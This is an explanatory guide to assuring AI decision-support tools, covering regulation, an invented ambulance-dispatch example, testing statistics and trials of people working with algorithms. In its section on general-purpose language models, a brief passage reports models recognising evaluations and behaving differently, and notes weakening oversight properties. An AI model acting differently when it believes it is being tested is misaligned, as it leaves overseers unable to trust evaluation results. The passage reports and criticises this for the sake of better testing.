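Two systems with the same level and criticality can need very different amounts of evidence if only one operator checks the output. At the September conference, EASA proposed that assurance should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how heavily people rely on the system. For AI tools that approved organisations use in their work, this means a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA was describing what a regulatory framework "should" do, so this is a principle for now, and organisations cannot yet use it to claim an exemption.

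Few tools pass the test as worded. A full check covers every output, including the times when the tool reports nothing, and an independent check uses information that did not come from the tool. For example, an image-analysis tool might mark cracks on an aircraft part. An inspector who re-examines only the marked areas can catch false alarms but not missed cracks, so the organisation is still relying on the tool to find the cracks.

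The ambulance tool has the same weakness. Handlers can check each of its 21 alerts a day by asking whether the patient is awake and breathing. They check its silence only if they keep listening for arrests on the other 500 or so calls as carefully as they did before. Suppose that, of the 2,000 arrests a year in the invented room, the tool and an unaided handler would both miss 150:

| Invented example | Arrests recognised in a year |
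|---|---:|
| Handlers without the tool | 1,600 |
| Handlers who act on every alert and keep listening | 1,850 |
| Handlers who act on every alert and trust its silence | 1,700 |

If handlers assume that no alert means no arrest, they miss 150 arrests a year that they would otherwise have caught. Managers might never notice, because handlers would still recognise 1,700 arrests, up from 1,600 before the tool was introduced. Reliance would also make downtime like that in the Copenhagen trial more dangerous, because handlers who had stopped listening for arrests themselves would recognise few while the tool was off. One way to estimate reliance is to ask what would happen if the tool were wrong, or switched off, for a whole shift without anyone being told.

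The UK's armed forces work under a similar rule. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". The people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. EASA's version removes the need for qualification if the checking is complete, while the ministry's is a sliding scale that applies to every system in scope. The ministry declined to put numbers on the scale, so two commanders could read the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

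JSP 936 gives more practical guidance on algorithms that advise people. The project should identify the advised person's other sources of information and where they come from, to show how much influence the algorithm is likely to have. For the ambulance tool, the other source is the caller. For an analyst looking at a target that an algorithm has picked out, it might be a second sensor, or there might be no other source. For every agreed context of use, projects must also state where people exercise control and who is ultimately responsible. The ministry admits that much of the policy is an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

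### How the law separates advice from decisions

US law comes close to making reliance the legal test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exclusion. The software must meet four criteria:

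1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

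Under the third criterion, software that gives a specific output or directive normally counts as a device. The FDA says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device.

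Time pressure also affects the fourth criterion, because a clinician with no time to review the software's reasons is relying on its output, however clear the explanation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved this concern from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still has not said which decisions are "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the agency will also consider the level of automation. An American version of the ambulance tool would probably fail the fourth criterion, because a handler has seconds to act and cannot review how the model calculated a probability from a voice. The tool would then be subject to FDA oversight, but that would not amount to a ban.

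The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by what they are used for rather than who uses them. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas and water, as well as systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or dispatch emergency services. The list would therefore cover the ambulance tool even if it only gave advice.

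A supplier can take a system out of Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act limits this to a few situations, such as narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work for an assessment. A program that files recordings of old calls might qualify, but an alert during a live call could hardly do so, since its purpose is to influence the handler.

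High-risk systems must then meet Article 14, on human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume nothing is wrong because the system has raised no alert, despite contrary evidence. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

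American and European law treat human supervision in nearly opposite ways. In the United States, software may be exempt from device regulation if a clinician can properly review its recommendations. In the EU, competent supervision is one of the requirements for a high-risk system, and the system is still classed as high-risk when it meets that requirement.

The European duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. EASA drafted its proposed aviation rules in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

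### Überlingen: when advice becomes an order

Calling a system "advisory" leaves its authority largely undefined, as aviation's experience with the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) shows. TCAS, which contains no trained model, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon a collision could occur. It first warns the crew that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken and displayed instruction such as to climb or descend. The units on two equipped aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves and should start it within about five seconds.

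On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. In the Zurich control centre, a single controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the conflict warning system. The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what TCAS had instructed either crew to do. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

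German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS advisory. They also criticised how aviation had introduced TCAS, because the rules and manuals from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's own manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months before the accident, a Japan Airlines crew had also followed a controller's instruction against TCAS and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets.

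ICAO has since made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The output is still called an advisory and a pilot still moves the controls, but TCAS makes the decision in nearly every case. Airbus also offers a mode in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, though this hardly changes who makes the decision.

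At Überlingen, a person's instruction overrode a correct output, so the accident does not show that people should keep the final say. The crew could not see the advisory on the other aircraft and had only seconds to decide which to follow, the instruction or their own system. More freedom to disagree would not have helped, because the TCAS manoeuvre works best when both crews comply. For a system like this, the operator does better to admit that the algorithm decides, make the rule clear to everyone involved, and demand evidence strong enough to justify that authority.

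### Can the user disagree?

An operator can check whether its tool really only advises by taking each decision in the written record and asking four questions about the person who is supposed to make it, assuming an ordinary member of staff on a busy shift.

1. **Time.** How long does the person have between seeing the output and the moment when its effects become hard to undo, and is that longer than a proper check takes?
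2. **Information.** Can the person see or find out anything, apart from the output itself, that would reveal a mistake?
3. **Skill.** Could the person make the decision without the tool, and will that still be true after two years of using it?
4. **Freedom.** Do the rules, the performance targets and the likely blame afterwards allow the person to disagree?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the operator should treat the tool's output as the decision. The operator can then redesign the job until the answer changes, or assure the tool as if it acted alone. A yes is provisional, because only experiments with real users can show whether they catch errors. The operator should also ask the questions separately about times when the tool shows nothing, because people rarely think to question an empty screen.

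The invented ambulance tool gives different answers in three designs. EASA's levels apply only to aviation, but they serve well enough as labels.

| Invented example | Alert only | Automatic dispatch with override | No handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest EASA level | 1B | 2A, or 3A if the handler cannot check every dispatch | 3B, or 3A with a supervisor on call |
| Time | Yes | Only if the check ends before the crew is committed | No |
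| Information | Yes, from the caller | Yes, if the handler still asks | No |
| Skill | Yes, with practice | At risk | No |
| Freedom | Yes, if managers accept dismissed alerts | Doubtful | No |

If the algorithm only issues an alert, the handler sees a prompt, asks whether the patient is breathing and decides. The alert reports a probability, as a Level 1A tool would, but it also invites a choice between two courses of action, so the rule for doubtful cases places it at Level 1B. The answer most likely to change is the one about the handler's freedom. If managers start reviewing every dismissed alert but never an accepted one, handlers will soon learn to accept them all.

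In the second design, the tool sends an ambulance as soon as the probability passes the threshold, and the handler can recall it. About 16 ambulances a day would go to calls that are not cardiac arrests. Some of those callers would need an ambulance anyway, though perhaps less urgently than someone else. Suppose a handler needs 30 seconds to establish that a patient is breathing normally. If the crew takes a minute to set off, the handler can stop a needless journey. If the tool diverts a crew already on the road, the crew may have turned away from another patient before the handler finishes checking.

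The override also puts unequal pressure on the handler. A handler who recalls an ambulance from a real arrest may have to explain a death, but one who lets an unnecessary ambulance continue will probably not be questioned. Handlers may therefore seldom use the override, even when they have the time and the information. The override also doesn't help with the 300 arrests that the tool misses, because the tool dispatches no ambulance to recall. Someone still has to listen to those calls and send an ambulance without a prompt from the tool.

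The tool flags more arrests than unaided handlers recognise, but that comparison covers only one of the handler's jobs. The tool as described cannot ask for an address or coach a caller through chest compressions, so replacing the handler would require a different and much larger system. Removing handlers would also mean missing the 150 arrests that they would have caught after the tool failed to flag them. A supervisor who covers several calls and steps in when the system raises an alarm would help only with the mistakes that trigger an alarm.

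The answers can change even if the software stays the same. JSP 936 requires projects to re-examine how people exercise control whenever the context of use changes. In the invented room, a new rota could leave one handler covering two desks at night, as the Zurich controller was. A handler who has time to question an alert at noon might have to accept the same alert at three in the morning without questioning it. The operator would then have given the tool more authority by changing the rota.

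## Testing the algorithm: targets, data and sample sizes

Once an operator has decided what its tool may do, it can work out how the tool's output could contribute to harm and test for each possibility. Suppliers tend to start with a headline accuracy figure instead, so the buyer has to guess which accidents that level of accuracy makes less likely.

### From hazards to targets

In the invented ambulance control room, the main hazard is that a patient in cardiac arrest goes without chest compressions. The tool can contribute to this in four ways. It can miss an arrest. It can raise false alerts on other calls, which waste time and may lead handlers to ignore the real ones. It can raise a correct alert too late to help. Or it can display a probability that is much too high or too low, so the handler gives the alert the wrong weight.

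Each failure needs a target, and the obvious yardstick is how well the room copes today. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, suggest it as one basis for deciding how much risk to accept, along with existing standards and the views of experts and users. The invented room might settle on these:

| Invented example | Performance today | Target for the tool |
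|---|---|---|
| Missing alert | Handlers miss 20% of arrests | Misses fewer than 20%, on enough cases to rule out luck |
| Wrong alert | No alerts | At most 3% of other calls, or about 16 a day |
| Late alert | Handlers take a median of 60 seconds to recognise an arrest | At least half of correct alerts within 45 seconds |
| Misleading probability | Handlers see no probability | Of alerts displayed at about 30%, about 30% are arrests |

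These targets suit a tool that only advises. An operator would want far fewer false alerts if each one automatically sent an ambulance, and fewer missed arrests if handlers were likely to rely on the absence of an alert.

A target for the probabilities is easy to forget. They should be calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as predicted. Only about 22% of the invented tool's alerts are real arrests, so the probabilities it shows should average about 22% across all alerts. If they average 70%, handlers will probably trust the alerts too much at first and too little later.

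Separate targets also stop a good overall score from hiding a dangerous kind of error. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 70 is much more dangerous than reading it as 30, but each counts as one mistake in an accuracy score.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside the model. It has six stages:

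1. Scoping. The team describes the whole system, including anyone who checks the output, and decides what the trained component must do to keep it safe. The requirement doesn't yet mention any technology. For the ambulance tool, it might be to warn the handler of a possible arrest in time for compressions to help.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns this into something measurable. Hawkins and colleagues start with a car that must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing, and end with an accuracy of at least 93% and a position within five pixels of the true one. They also require robustness targets, for inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as pictures taken in poor light.
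3. Data. The team specifies what the data must contain and assembles three separate sets, for building the model, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
4. Learning. Developers build several candidate models, test them, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. They may also use mathematical proof, although a proof that tiny changes to each pixel will not alter the answer says little about rain.
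6. Deployment. The team connects the model to the real equipment, runs it through realistic scenarios and arranges to check that its assumptions still hold in service.

A bad result at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the ambulance tool fails verification on calls from mobile phones, for instance, the developers may need more such calls or the operator may need to narrow the claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the full process produced 34 pieces of safety evidence.

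An operator that buys a finished tool will see little of stages 3 and 4 unless its contract gives it access to the developers' records. It can still write its own requirements and verify the tool on its own calls. If it has to choose, verification is worth more than the records, because it tests the product where people will use it. Hawkins and colleagues say that verification should be more independent when the tool is more critical, ranging from separate data to a separate team or organisation.

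The method covers only the trained component, so the safety requirements for the wider service have to come from elsewhere. It mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. It also sets no pass mark, so a team could complete every stage and still have to argue about whether 85% is good enough.

### Choosing the data

Test data can represent the operating domain only if someone has described that domain in writing. For the ambulance room, the description would cover the telephone system, the languages callers speak, background noise, night shifts, and callers who are not in the same room as the patient. Hawkins and colleagues then ask whether the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

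Relevance means that the data come from conditions like those in service. Old recordings from a telephone system that has been replaced might not be relevant, and neither might calls from another country. Completeness means that the data cover the ways in which conditions vary, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In one example, a system has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. No practical collection will cover them all well, so the team has to record the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

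Balance concerns how many examples of each kind the data contains. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that had impressive results, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. The model's average performance over those patients would reveal little about how well it worked for women.

Accuracy depends largely on the labels, the answers recorded as correct. In a study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues describe, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of a majority vote. The ambulance room would take its labels from the crews' findings. If a handler missed a cardiac arrest and sent nobody, no crew recorded anything, and the call may enter the test as "not an arrest". A tool that correctly flagged the call would then be marked wrong.

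Hawkins and colleagues want testers to include plenty of difficult cases and push a model until it fails. This helps to find failures but doesn't show how often they would happen in normal use, because an ordinary week contains far fewer difficult cases. The operator therefore needs two datasets. One should include every call from a continuous period, ideally a full year, to estimate rates. The other should contain difficult calls that testers have chosen or staged to find weaknesses. Combining the results would distort the estimated rates.

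### The AI Clinician: testing without a right answer

Sometimes experts do not agree on the right decision, so testers cannot label it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, faced this problem with the AI Clinician, a research system developed at Imperial College London. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors have no agreed standard for these doses. Following the principles of AMLAS, the researchers used clinical opinion and the literature to define four decisions that would be plainly dangerous, and counted how often doctors had made them in past records:

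| Situation and dangerous decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors made the dangerous decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

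The records contained 984,269 decision points. Doctors made one of the dangerous decisions at 21,489 of them, and the AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. It did significantly better than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the fourth, which arose only 661 times, the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors have no exact cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the researchers repeated the comparison at a range of thresholds.

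They then retrained the system with a penalty for each dangerous decision. The new version recommended 18,929 dangerous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors made. They estimated that its performance fell only slightly.

The AI Clinician recommended "dangerous" decisions less often than doctors made them, but this does not show that it is 12% safer than a doctor, because avoiding such decisions is not always an improvement. In two of the situations, doctors made the "dangerous" decision more than half the time, which suggests that many had a reason. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some probably did. For example, a doctor might tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well, and the records probably included some patients who were dying and no longer receiving full treatment.

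The researchers also counted the retrained system's decisions in its training data, using the same four rules they had penalised it for breaking. The result shows that the system learned the rules, but it isn't the independent verification that AMLAS asks for. The study also didn't measure what would have happened to patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the original training data came from 17,083 patients in a database of Boston intensive care admissions between 2001 and 2012. A hospital elsewhere would want to repeat the count on its own recent patients.

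Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient and leave field testing for later, but it is still worth copying. For example, a power company's engineers may disagree about the best response to an overloaded line, but they can probably list a dozen responses that none of them would accept and count how often a tool suggests one.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose testers play the invented ambulance tool 100 recorded arrests and it flags 85. Another 100 arrests might have given 80 or 90. A 95% confidence interval shows how much luck could matter: if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the tool's true sensitivity. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the simplest version is:

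*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This gives 78% to 92%. The formula works badly for small samples and for results near 100%, so the figures below use a refinement called the Wilson interval.

| Invented example | Share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 85 of 100 arrests | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| 340 of 400 arrests | 85% | 81% to 88% |
| 1,700 of 2,000 arrests | 85% | 83% to 86% |

With 100 arrests, the interval includes the handlers' 80%, so the tool might be no better than they are. With 400 arrests, the interval excludes 80%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many arrests. At one arrest per 100 calls, 400 arrests would require 40,000 calls.

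The comparison so far treats the handlers' 80% as exact, although it is also an estimate. Because the handlers took the same calls, testers can do better by comparing the tool and the handler call by call. Calls on which the two agree do not affect the difference between them. If the tool alone catches *b* arrests and the handlers alone catch *c*, the difference in sensitivity is approximately:

(*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

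In the invented room, the tool and the handlers both miss the same 150 of the year's 2,000 arrests, so the tool catches 250 that the handlers miss, and the handlers catch 150 that the tool misses. The tool's advantage is between 3 and 7 percentage points. With 400 arrests in the same proportions, it is between 0.6 and 9.4 points, a range that only just excludes zero.

Performance is harder to measure in small groups. Suppose that callers who speak English as a second language account for 100 of the arrests each year, and that the tool flags 78 of them. The 95% interval runs from 69% to 85%. The tool could be working as well for these callers as for everyone else, or it could be missing nearly a third of their arrests, and a full year of calls is too few to tell. The operator could add recordings from earlier years or from neighbouring services, if they are similar enough. Otherwise it should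 say in the assurance case that the evidence for this group is weak, and tell handlers not to be reassured by the absence of an alert on those calls. When the operator tests many groups, about one in 20 of these intervals will miss the true value by chance, so one bad result among 20 groups is a reason to collect more data on that group before drawing a conclusion.

Some failures should almost never happen, such as an alert appearing on the wrong handler's screen. Testers may see none at all, but that does not mean the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

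(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so:

*r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure, a result known as the rule of three. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

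The invented room takes 30,000 calls in about eight weeks, so it can test for misplaced alerts fairly quickly, but collecting 30,000 arrests would take 15 years. No realistic test could therefore show that the tool misses fewer than one arrest in 10,000, and an operator should be suspicious of any supplier who says otherwise. The rule also assumes that testers would have noticed every failure and that the cases are typical of the service and independent, so replaying the same 3,000 calls ten times does not count as testing 30,000.

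### When a supplier's figures fail elsewhere

Results from one hospital may not hold in another, even when the test was large. Epic, which sells records software used by many US hospitals, released a sepsis-warning model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on past records from their own hospital, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis developed in about 7% of the stays.

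According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a later review, the model flagged 18% of all stays at the alert threshold but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Of its alerts, 12% were correct.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside checks, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

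Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, offer some likely reasons. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Epic had also compared the model's predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria. Before buying a model, an operator can check for both faults by asking which inputs depend on staff having already spotted the problem and who decided what counted as a case.

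Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It performed better than the first version at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. This time the results from Epic's own tests, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to those Wong and colleagues found.

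But a ward cannot tell from the AUC how many alerts to expect. *Transforming sepsis management*, another review, argues that buyers also need the sensitivity and the share of correct alerts at the threshold they will use. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. Across the sites, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, staff would have had to evaluate 24 high scores at the best site and 69 at the worst.

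The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied widely. On a scale of 0 to 100, it was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores that early. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as misses would reduce the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. This would be harsh, since nobody can give much warning of a condition that a patient has almost on arrival. But a hospital that expected the model to detect 60% of all its sepsis patients would be expecting too much.

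By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, seven years after its release and four years after the Michigan study.

### General-purpose language models

Suppose a supplier instead offers the invented room a general-purpose language model that reads a live transcript of the call and writes a short warning. The same targets and sample sizes apply, but testers have more to check. The model may respond differently when given the same transcript twice, or when a caller says "breathing funny" instead of "not breathing right".

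Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 models. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, and put each question to each model six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. From the same results, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times. For the same five models, this was between 80.5% and 92.4%.

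A small gap on a single try can become much larger when all 16 must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on all 16. But the errors were not purely random. If they had been, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time, would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of groups. It actually did so in 92.4%. Averaged across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

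A single try will reveal an error that happens every time, but will usually miss one that happens one time in six. Six tries have about a 67% chance of catching it. Rewording a question can reveal errors that repeating it would miss. Among the 12 best models, in most of the four-question groups with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. An operator should therefore repeat and reword its test cases, but should not count the repeats as extra cases. If it puts 100 transcripts to a model 16 times each, its sample size is still 100. Kelly and colleagues likewise treat the group as the unit when they calculate their margins of error.

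The percentages Kelly and colleagues report do not predict how often a model will fail in a control room, because they kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The study is more useful as a design for an operator's own test. It also shows why testers should record the exact version and settings. Turning down the reasoning effort on Gemini 4 Carbon reduced its score on all 16 answers from 80.5% to 63.1%. One model used to develop the questions was no longer available for the main test, and its supplier was sending requests to a successor.

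Language models can also guess when they should admit that they do not know. The models declined to commit themselves in only 4% of their wrong answers. Some hedged more often than others, but Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether hedging is a useful warning. A test that counts only right answers encourages guessing, because "I can't tell" never scores. For the ambulance room, testers could count wrong answers and refusals separately and include recordings that cut off too early for anyone to judge, where the correct response is to say so.

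A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits, it found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these figures and criticises the company for saying almost nothing about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports more broadly that several properties that help people oversee advanced models are weakening.

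These concerns matter most for models that act on their own over many steps. A model that reads one transcript has less scope to behave differently, and a small classifier that turns sound into a probability cannot recognise a test. For a language model, the operator can still reduce the risk with little effort by using real past calls in their usual format and removing anything that marks them as a test. The operator can also compare the results with those on live calls in a shadow trial, where nobody receives the model's output.

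## Testing people and algorithm together

Tests of the algorithm alone measure how often its output is right, but results also depend on how people respond to that output and what they do when there is none. Staff and algorithm together can do worse than either alone, so an operator has to test them together.

### The same tool, two results

In the invented ambulance control room, a call-by-call review puts the number of arrests that the handlers and the tool both miss at 160 a year, slightly more than the 150 the room had assumed. The year's 2,000 arrests then divide as follows:

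| Invented example | Tool flags it | Tool misses it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handler alone recognises it | 1,460 | 140 | 1,600 |
| Handler alone misses it | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

The tool can add to recognition only through the 240 arrests that it alone catches, and its silence mainly endangers the 140 that only the handler catches. Let *a* be the share of the 240 in which the handler acts on the alert, and *d* the share of the 140 that handlers drop because no alert appears:

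arrests recognised = 1,600 + 240 × *a* − 140 × *d*

If handlers act on half of the 240 alerts and drop a fifth of the 140, they gain 120 arrests and lose 28, so recognition rises to 1,692, or 84.6%. If they act on a fifth of the 240 and drop half of the 140, they gain 48 and lose 70, so recognition falls to 1,578, or 78.9%, which is below the 80% they reached without the tool. The tool flags 85% of arrests in both cases.

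Handlers who drop half of the 140 must act on about 30% of the useful alerts to break even. Nobody can work out *a* or *d* from recordings of the tool and the handlers working separately, so the operator has to observe handlers using the tool.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The Copenhagen trial is the nearest real equivalent. Blomberg and colleagues took calls that the tool had flagged and chose at random whether the alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. Most of the 5,242 calls they randomised turned out not to be cardiac arrests. After they removed those and some others, such as repeat calls about the same incident, 654 remained:

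| Copenhagen trial | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The 95% interval for the difference in recognition runs from about −2 to +7 percentage points, so the alerts may have helped a little or not at all. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without an alert, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. Even without a tool, staff would recognise many of the arrests it flags. Of the 1,700 arrests that the tool flags in the invented room, handlers recognise 1,460 on their own.

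The results also give a rough value for *a*. Without alerts, dispatchers would probably have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests, and with alerts they missed 22. The alerts therefore prevented about a quarter of the likely misses, though the true share could be zero. Dispatchers had reasons to ignore alerts. More than four in five were false, and according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool did not explain its predictions. In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have given dispatchers more training. They calculated that acting on every alert in both groups would have found 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest.

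The trial could not measure *d*, because it included only calls that the tool flagged. The tool missed about 15% of the 1,110 arrests among the calls it processed. Dispatchers may have recognised those arrests as often as before, or less often because no alert appeared. To find out, researchers would have to randomise before the tool produces any output, for example by switching it on for some shifts and off for others. The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls, so anything they learned from the alerts could also have improved their performance in the group without alerts.

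### Breast screening in Sweden

A much larger trial had a better result. The Swedish trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI group worked. Software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, and the software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the trial's findings:

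| Swedish trial | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing that the AI arrangement was no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

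This design is more useful to an operator than Copenhagen's because it compares one whole service with another. The researchers randomised every woman before the software scored her mammogram, and counted the cancers that appeared later. The results therefore include any harm from radiologists being less careful when the software found nothing. They do not separate the effect of the decision support from that of giving high-risk mammograms a second reader.

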